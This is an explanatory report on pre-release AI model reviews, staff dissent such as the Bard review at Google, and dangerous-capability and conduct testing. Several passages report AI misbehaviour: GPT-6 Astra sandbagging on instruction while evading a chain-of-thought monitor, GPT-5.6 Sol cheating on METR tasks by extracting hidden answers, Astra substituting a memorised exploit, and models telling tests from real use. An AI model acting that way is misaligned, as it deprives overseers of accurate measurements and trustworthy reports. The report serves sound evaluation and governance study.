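# How AI developers review a language model before release, and what happens when their own staff disagree

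## What a pre-release review is and who takes part

A pre-release review is the set of tests, written assessments and approvals that an AI developer requires before it offers a model to the public. Developers mostly design these reviews themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, risk management in the field remains largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement. Most reviewers work for the company that developed the model. They see things that outsiders rarely see, but any of them who thinks the company has reached the wrong conclusion is disagreeing with their own employer.

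### Why a developer has to test a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Instead of writing out rules for the model to follow, developers train it. An algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors.

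Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers shape its behaviour by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

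During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which can differ in ways that matter for safety. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported such differences in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 model. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety test results.) Some checkpoints did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, others on tests of hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the scores of every checkpoint in its final assessment, regardless of which version it planned to release. It also tested "helpful-only" checkpoints, which lack the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. An evaluator who reports an alarming result therefore has to specify which checkpoint produced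 it, since a manager who disputes the result may be talking about a different one.

Developers have to review a language model by giving it questions and tasks and examining what it produces, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody can yet read very reliably. The model's code mostly describes how to do the arithmetic, so reviewers can't search it for a harmful line as they could with ordinary software. Researchers have methods for looking inside a model, and Anthropic used some of them on Opus 4.6, but these supplement testing and can't replace it.

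Tests only sample behaviour, so a model that answers a thousand prompts safely may still fail on the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could allow a dangerous ability to go unnoticed. Two careful, honest people can look at the same results and reach different conclusions about the model.

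### From finished training to launch

Suppose a company has just finished training a model; call it Larch. Titles and committees differ between companies, so what follows is a composite.

The product team wants to release the model because it has customers waiting, a planned release date, and possibly a competitor's announcement to respond to. These are legitimate reasons, since an unreleased model doesn't help customers or earn money. Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight the product team's wishes carry. For instance, Anthropic's account of its decision to release Opus 4.6 covers the safety teams and executives but doesn't mention product managers or lawyers.

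The company's own staff start using Larch before it goes on sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Anthropic added a similar review in February 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. For the first time, the company set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before wide internal use, in case it damaged the company's own systems. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers use such models for safety research and to generate training data for other models, with little outside oversight. Some of the risk therefore arises well before release, so the term "pre-release" is a little misleading.

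An internal evaluator is an employee who tests a model or judges its risks for the developer. Some run large automated test sets. Others do red teaming, which means deliberately trying, by hand or with programs, to make the model misbehave so that the company finds the faults before the public does. Still others run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, such as planning work on a biological weapon.

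The company's safety framework sets out what it must do about a bad result. This is a published policy that specifies which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the evaluators conclude that Larch could significantly help a person with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon, such a framework might require filters on the model's answers and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

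Security staff maintain that protection and the sandboxes, which are sealed-off computers where engineers can run Larch without internet access. Legal staff check what the company has to document or file, and where. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI and for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose models.

Outside evaluators take part at the company's invitation and include government institutes, non-profit research groups and specialist firms. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several such groups, including government bodies, to test for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. Outside evaluators usually do the smaller share of the work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who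 get a closer view by working inside the company with access to its systems, documents or staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for this in November 2026, though the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objected that the terms fall short of what the company's chief executive had pledged.

The company then writes up the findings. Larch will get its own system card, and may also lead the company to change its risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose. At Anthropic, the system card covers one new model, while the risk report covers all the company's models and appears on its own schedule. A developer can revise its overall judgement of risk in this report. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised its estimate of the danger that its models might act in ways it did not intend from "very low" to "low",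 after incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes, as a long-term aim, a more demanding document called a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind used in other safety-critical industries.

For Opus 4.6, three teams of evaluators reported on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a fourth team criticised their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision on which level of safeguards the model required. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In most companies, the directors read summaries of the test results written by other people, and their main power is to question or replace the chief executive.

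The executive who decides on Larch can approve the release, refuse it, restrict who gets the model, or hold it back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026. A launch-blocking finding from an evaluator stops the release until the company has resolved the finding.

### Four things an employee can dispute

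Suppose one of the evaluators tries 200 times to trick Larch with a disguised request, and three times gets working code for breaking into a company's network. She objects to the launch, which is planned for Friday. Her objection could be about any of four things, and the argument goes better if everyone knows which one.

A disagreement could be about a fact, such as whether the code really worked, whether the final checkpoint still produces it, or whether a more skilled attacker would have succeeded thirty times instead of three. In principle more testing answers such questions, but the available tests may stop being informative first. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's benchmark tasks that they could no longer show whether the model was able to do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought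 the model could fully replace such a researcher with the supporting software available then or soon, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software.

The disagreement could be about how much risk is acceptable. The evaluator and the executive may agree on the three successes in 200, and that some criminal will eventually find the trick, but still differ over whether to launch. Experiments can't resolve this, because the answer depends on how much one values the benefits and on who would suffer the harm. Anthropic judged that its safeguards on Mythos Preview made the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and considered that sufficient. A colleague could accept every measurement behind that judgement and still argue that a catastrophe calls for a stricter standard.

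The disagreement could be about whether a safeguard is adequate. Suppose the company responds to the three failures by adding a filter that scans Larch's answers for attack code. The evaluator might agree with the executive about the danger and how much risk is tolerable, but doubt that the filter will work. The factual question here is about the protection around the model and the ingenuity of future attackers. The remedy is also different, since a better filter may be enough without retraining Larch. Her doubt would be reasonable, because users can still sometimes get harmful answers out of protected models by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. After its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI itself concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

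The disagreement could also be about who has the right to decide. Perhaps the executive approved Larch without the committee review that the company's framework requires. Or the evaluator may think that a decision with these stakes belongs to the board or to a government. She could object on either ground even if she believes Larch is harmless. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish audits of a model's behaviour from audits of governance, which examine who holds decision rights, how concerns are escalated and who can override a safety gate.

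Real disputes tend to mix questions of fact, acceptable risk and authority. The LaMDA dispute of 2022, in which a Google engineer claimed that a chatbot was sentient and the company rejected the claim, was primarily about a question of fact. A company can respond to an objection about acceptable risk with more test results, which don't address the objection. An employee who has lost an argument about the facts can start arguing about authority without noticing that the subject has changed. The evidence that would vindicate an employee also differs from case to case. Even if a transcript proves that Larch wrote the code, it can't prove that launching was wrong.

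### The evaluator's position

An evaluator who disputes any of these is in an awkward position, because the company owns the weights, transcripts and test results that serve as evidence. She can't show them to an outside expert for a second opinion unless the company agrees.

The developer also sets the deadline. Anthropic reported that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluation and fix problems. The company did not think this had been a significant risk with that model, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Two months later, late in its review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which leaves little spare time for an evaluator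 who wants another month.

The company gains from the launch, and the evaluator often does too, if she is partly paid in shares. The company also has reasons to want problems found, because a dangerous product can drive away customers and bring lawsuits. It pays her to look for trouble, and the admissions about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's own documents. The larger difficulty is that her job depends on people who may want a different answer at the time. Banks and listed companies partly address this through internal audit, a department that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI developers and find little evidence that independent checks there now extend to governance. They also acknowledge that real independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company that its founders still lead.

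At-will employment makes the problem worse. Under this rule, the default in nearly every US state, an employer can dismiss a worker at any time and for almost any reason, or for none, and the worker can leave just as freely. Contracts and statutes prohibit some dismissals, such as those made in retaliation (to punish an employee for raising a concern), but the dismissed employee usually has to prove that such a protection applies.

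A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to disclose the company's private information, normally even after the job ends. This information includes nearly everything an internal evaluator could use to support a public warning, although the law protects some disclosures, such as certain reports to the authorities.

When a developer dismisses an employee who has talked to outsiders about safety, the reason is hard to establish from outside, because the same conversation can be described as raising a concern or as a breach of confidence. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI cites violations of its rules on sensitive information as the reason it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and the researchers call that a pretext.

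## Responsible-innovation teams and review against company principles

Before AI developers wrote safety frameworks about weapons and hacking, the large technology companies mostly reviewed their AI projects against their own published ethical principles. A responsible-innovation team is a group within a company that does this review. Google's Responsible Innovation team is well documented because the company published yearly accounts of the work and employees later told reporters how the review of the chatbot Bard had gone.

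### Google's principles and the people who applied them

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Google also promised not to build four kinds of technology: weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights, and technology likely to cause overall harm.

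A reviewer can usually tell whether a product is a weapon, but "overall harm" is much harder to judge, and Google's principles allowed it to proceed despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risk. Google said in December 2018 that it had deliberately kept the principles high-level so they could adapt to new technology and circumstances. But a reviewer and an executive can therefore apply the same sentence to the same chatbot and reach opposite answers, and the text doesn't show which of them is wrong.

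Jen Gennai, who had led user research in Google's trust and safety group, helped write the company's principles in 2017 and founded its Responsible Innovation team the next year, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team started with about six full-time employees and drew on social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, some of them part-time. Google counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Business Insider noted at the time that Google announced the formal review structure soon after reports that executives had shut legal and security staff out of discussions of a censored search engine for China.

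Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes the three levels the structure had by 2021. The first consisted of privacy and safety specialists inside the product teams. The second was the Responsible Innovation team and several specialised committees, including one for health and two for Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other businesses. The third and highest was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior executives from product, research and business, which took the hardest cases and set policy across products. Google had also promised an external advisory group. It announced one in March 2019 but dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to a member, so the formal structure remained internal.

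### How a project went through review

Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes how a product team could begin by attending office hours with the experts before planning a finished application. Any team could ask for advice based on the company's principles, and reviewers also looked through new research papers and product ideas themselves.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, lists the steps of a review. Reviewers identified the relevant principles and analysed how large the benefits and harms might be and how many people they would reach. They consulted in-house experts on privacy, security and fairness, and compared the project with earlier decisions. They then recommended technical tests and changes to the product. Finally, they decided whether Google should pursue the application, and that decision could become a precedent for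 later reviews.

One team working on Google Translate, for example, applied for a review of a dataset it had built to measure gender errors in translation. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), the reviewers examined why the team had used Wikipedia biographies and how it had tried to represent women and men equally. They recommended publishing an account of how the team had made and tested the data. This was an easy case because the team had requested the review and no launch depended on the outcome.

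An anonymous former employee described a much less orderly process in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Requests arrived through an online form called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS, and staff assigned them to reviewers. Reviews had no deadline unless someone specified that a product was about to launch, and no alert went out if the assigned reviewer was away. The source said some reviewers had no technical background and didn't understand the systems they were judging. Google replied that the article's claims were old, reflected one person's view and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

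Whether a review's findings were binding depended on the product. At Google Cloud, a committee of four senior executives reviewed custom AI deals and had to agree unanimously. Elsewhere, ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, two employees told Bloomberg (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, published in Insurance Journal, 2023). The exceptions, which Gennai's team had to review, included research papers and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said reviewers could ask a product team to work with the fairness testers, but the team could refuse because the two groups reported to different leaders.

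### What reviewers stopped or changed

The reviews led Google to give up some business. In 2018 the executive council backed a proposal from Google Cloud's reviewers not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service. With the council's approval, Google Cloud later released a much narrower tool that recognises celebrities. In 2019 a Cloud committee rejected a product for judging creditworthiness because, with the technology and data then available, it could have disadvantaged people by race or gender. The committee reaffirmed the decision a year later. A second committee turned down many customer requests for similar custom systems, and Google Cloud eventually paused all such work.

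During the review of Imagen, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, employees' objections led to a better restriction. Reviewers worried about faked photographs of real people, and Google at first blocked the model from depicting any people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because competitors' models allowed it. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that an existing program could reliably pick out the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to permit people without photorealistic faces. It still declined to release the model publicly in 2022 without further safeguards, because Imagen tended to produce lighter-skinned people and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

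These examples come from Google's own reports, and companies tend to choose case studies that reflect well on them. Still, Google gave up potential revenue by declining to sell facial recognition, so it would be too cynical to dismiss the whole review process as having no effect.

Google's refusals to release a chatbot look more damaging to the company in hindsight. Researchers at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, presented a conversational model called Meena in January 2020 and hoped to give the public limited access. Executives refused, saying it violated the company's principles on safety and fairness, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023. The researchers developed Meena into a larger model, LaMDA, and asked to add it to Google's voice assistant and to open a public demonstration. Executives turned down both requests. The two lead researchers, Daniel de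 Freitas and Noam Shazeer, eventually left Google in frustration.

In 2021 the executive council ruled that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review. The next year, the controversy over engineer Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA made executives even less willing to release it. Throughout this period, the people who cited the principles against a launch also had the power to prevent it, and reviewers had not yet had to resist executives who badly wanted to release a chatbot.

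### The Bard review

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over the competition. According to employees who spoke to Bloomberg, the leaders decided that the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

That month Gennai called a meeting of her group and told it that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Engineers still had to reach 100% in child safety, but fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, might not need 99%. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", she said, and that could be enough to launch. Different thresholds for different harms are defensible, but Google lowered the fairness threshold while it was hurrying to answer a competitor, and nothing in the reported remarks suggests that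 anyone had found biased answers to be less harmful than before.

Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA, in early February 2023. Around the same time, an employee pleaded in an internal message group for Google not to launch it, calling it "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. When Google asked staff to test the chatbot, one called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third that its scuba-diving advice could have killed someone.

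In the formal review in March, two reviewers working under Gennai submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. They thought Bard could produce false or dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) attributes this account to a *New York Times* report based on two people familiar with the process. The same reporting includes an allegation that Gennai altered the document before it went further, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she had overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public as an experiment on 21 March.

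Gennai disputed this account. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone and that she had "added to the list of potential risks" before passing the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. She said those leaders approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails, continued training and suitable disclaimers. She told the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed.

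The two accounts agree that the reviewers had serious concerns, that Gennai changed what they had written, and that executives then approved the launch. The accounts conflict on whether her changes made the risks look larger or smaller. She may have done both, by adding some risks to the list and deleting the recommendation. Her remark about the reviewers' role would explain a deletion but isn't an admission of one. The document isn't public, so the allegation remains unproven. An anonymous source's later claim in Fox Business that Gennai edited the responses adds little, because the source may be one of the people who had already spoken to other reporters.

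Gennai's statement about the reviewers' role doesn't fit well with Google's summary of the process, in which reviewers decide whether to pursue an application. This may be because the summary also gives the decision to a council of senior executives if several products might be affected. A language model that Google hoped to use throughout its business would surely qualify, and the group Gennai described resembles that council. But letting executives make the final decision doesn't obviously stop reviewers from recommending one, and a reviewer who had decided smaller cases could reasonably have expected to be able to say "don't launch".

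Fox Business reported that Gennai also defended her decision by arguing that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not typically go through the usual review steps. The anonymous former employee rejected this. The council's 2021 ruling required a full review before the launch of any large language model, so the argument depends on whether a public preview counts as a launch. Users who followed bad diving advice from Bard would face the same danger in either case.

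Defending the release, a Google representative told Business Insider that users and commentators widely recognised that the company had released Bard conservatively, "with significant caution and limits". In its launch announcement, Google (2023) acknowledged that large language models are "not without their faults". Some employees thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president in charge of search, later denied in the company's antitrust trial that it had rushed Bard out. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reported her denial with open disbelief.

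The factual disagreement was therefore mostly small. Google accepted that its chatbot would sometimes be wrong, and the reviewers presumably accepted that a disclaimer would help some users. They disagreed about how much risk was acceptable in a public trial, and then about whether the reviewers should have a say in that decision.

### Google's team after Bard

Google had already moved Responsible Innovation into its company-wide compliance office in 2022 and presented the move as a sign of maturity. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business claimed that the risk assessment then shifted from a model's possible effects on users to its possible effects on the company. No published assessment confirms this, but the worry is plausible because compliance offices exist partly to protect the company from legal trouble. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly worse answers to one group of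 people may treat them unfairly while creating little legal risk.

Google broke up the team in early 2024. Gennai left her position, and Google transferred 90% of the team to the trust and safety group within global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Global affairs also handles public policy and lobbying. That spring, Google said in *Building for our AI future* that it was also moving its research division's responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to bring them closer to the people building the models. It argued that the changes made responsibility clearer and said it was investing more in testing.

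Google rewrote its AI principles in February 2025. The new version, reproduced in Principles.design's *Google AI Principles*, has three themes: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google removed the list of technologies it would not build, which had entries for weapons and surveillance. Company leaders defended the change by citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Google kept the commitment to pursue projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. To stop a project that the old list prohibited, a reviewer now has to win an argument about its risks and benefits.

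Some of the newer rules are more concrete than the old principles, so testers have something definite to check. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes requirements a product must meet before launch. An application that generates sound or video, for instance, must include a reliable way to identify the output as AI-made, such as Google's SynthID watermark. "Executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI then assess the test results, safeguards and remaining risks, and decide whether to launch. At least on paper, this settles the question that Gennai and her reviewers had disagreed about.

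In 2026 Google describes its process as a four-phase "AI Responsibility Lifecycle", and it has again reorganised its responsibility staff. In early September it was due to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports concern about the team's access. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether these concerns will prove justified. But the move takes the team further from the people who build the models, and Google had argued two years earlier that responsibility teams work better near them.

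### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft built a narrower review with compulsory referral. It set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and its Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, requires product teams to report "sensitive uses" to that office. A use is sensitive if the system could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The process still relies on product teams to recognise when their product meets one of these conditions.

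Because of the review, Microsoft restricted which customers could use Custom Neural Voice, a service that produces synthetic speech resembling a particular person. It also defined the acceptable uses and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part. The company had a separate ethics and society team that helped designers apply its principles. Microsoft laid off that team in March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported, but kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased its overall investment in the area. In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft still described the compulsory sensitive-uses review as part of its process.

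Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and Meta said they would continue to support responsible development there. An adviser who works alongside the engineers hears about problems earlier, but also works for the people whose product she may want to delay.

Meta later changed its wider product reviews, which cover new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as well as AI. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new or complex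 problems. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk-review organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

There is a reasonable case for automating reviews, because human reviewers are slow and can be influenced by fatigue or concern about promotion, while a program can apply a known rule consistently to every product. But automated review depends heavily on a questionnaire that the product team fills in. The two Bard reviewers objected after looking at what the chatbot did. A questionnaire would have caught the same problem only if it had included a question about it and the people hoping to launch had answered candidly.

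### Why executives could overrule the reviewers

Review against principles worked best early, when changes were still easy to make. Restricting Imagen's pictures of people took an experiment and some time, and rejecting a credit product in 2019 disappointed a sales team. By March 2023, however, Google had publicly announced Bard, and its leaders believed that the core business was under threat. The reviewers could offer only their judgement that the likely harm was too great; they could not point to an agreed threshold that Bard had failed to meet. The executives who received the analysis came from product, research and business, and at least some of them had strong reasons to want the launch.

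If the allegation against Gennai is true, the edit may still have made no difference to the launch, because the same executives could have approved Bard after reading the original recommendation. But it would have considerably changed the record of their decision. Executives who approve a product against a written recommendation are accountable for doing so, and a board or a court can later ask them why. If the recommendation is removed before it reaches them, they can truthfully say that they never saw it.

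Giving reviewers a veto would solve this, but it could slow releases, and critics inside Google blamed the company's caution for letting OpenAI get ahead. It would also let a handful of reviewers, some perhaps without technical training, make decisions worth billions of dollars. Investors proposed a milder remedy in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), which asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, to make a board committee explicitly responsible for making sure management followed the AI Principles. Shareholders voted the proposal down. A rule that the reviewers' own text must reach the decision-makers unaltered, with the director's comments attached separately, would be an even smaller change, and it would have helped in March 2023.

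## The tests: from a finished checkpoint to a safety report

The Bard reviewers had no agreed threshold. By 2026 the largest AI developers had built their reviews around measurements, often with a score that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it covers nearly every step of such a review and describes the doubts fairly openly. OpenAI first published the card on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and the card mostly compares it with a predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

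### Choosing a checkpoint and its safeguards

Evaluators start by choosing a checkpoint and deciding which safeguards to leave on. A commercial model has several. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests, separate programs called classifiers scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and the company can restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep trying to get them. Evaluators remove as many safeguards as they can when they want to know what the model is able to do, and leave them on when they want to know what a customer could get out of it.

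The name "GPT-6 Astra" therefore covers several slightly different systems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked on a "near-final, representative version". SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. A result from one version is evidence about another only if the two behave alike, and developers sometimes make versions behave differently on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a refusal rate measured on Fable would be a poor guide to Mythos.

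Refusals can also change the result of a capability test. OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's expert threshold of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher, more cautious figure, though it surely overstates what Astra knows.

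A helpful-only version should avoid this problem, but it can have others. On a task that involved predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary one scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score. The difference may be due to chance, or the extra training may have reduced the model's ability somewhat.

### Dangerous-capability tests

In these tests, evaluators give the model tasks, tools and a limit on time or computing power, then compare its score with a threshold. OpenAI tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do AI research), and defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each.

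In biology, a High model can give a novice meaningful help with a known severe threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human involvement. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. On 322 questions about virology experiments, it scored 56%, above a threshold of 31% based on the performance of human experts. On correcting mistakes in published laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%.

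Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four Critical tests, so OpenAI did not apply the Critical level. These tests are rather indirect. In one, the model predicts which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria. OpenAI acknowledged that it was difficult to set thresholds for the three newest tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. An evaluator could accept every score and still disagree with where the threshold was set.

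Developers can also reword a threshold between releases. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had changed how it describes the threat from new biological and chemical weapons. The description had covered models that significantly help threat actors, but was changed to cover models that can substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. He considered the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and complained that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in its own policy. If he is right, a reader comparing two system cards could think the later model is safer when the threshold is just harder to reach.

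Astra's cybersecurity results have a different weakness. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra's success rate on that set was 31.5%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, but the second is the better guide to how Astra handles new flaws.

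OpenAI also had experts supervise Astra, without giving it hints, while it attacked real software. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then looked closely at the setup and realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The first result alone would have overstated Astra's ability.

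OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. One route to that level requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, against 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A manager who wanted fewer restrictions could have used that last result to argue for High, but OpenAI chose the reading that required more safeguards.

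OpenAI tested Astra's AI research ability on 41 bugs from the company's own experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which was better than Sol's score but below the High threshold.

Capability tests can easily underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy in 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from partly trained, final and helpful-only checkpoints.

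That check works only if the signs are visible. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. A second program read Astra's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged questions. The same program had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. A low score from Astra is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than the same score from Sol, although the experiment isn't evidence that Astra sandbags on its own, because it was following instructions.

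### How scoring changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, had tested Sol earlier in 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR had both the final checkpoint and a version with fewer safeguards. The difficulty was that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

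METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

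Cheating doesn't show whether a model could have done the task properly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting a stolen answer as completed work is hard to defend as a measure of how much useful research the model can do, but it makes more sense for someone worried about what the model will do to reach a goal. Depending on how they score cheating, two evaluators with the same transcripts could report numbers that differ by a factor of more than 20.

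METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, but it based this largely on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That judgement seems reasonable, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it.

### Tests for deception and unauthorised actions

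In a conduct test, evaluators put the model in a situation where misbehaving would be convenient and count how often it misbehaves. A grader, usually another model, reads the transcripts.

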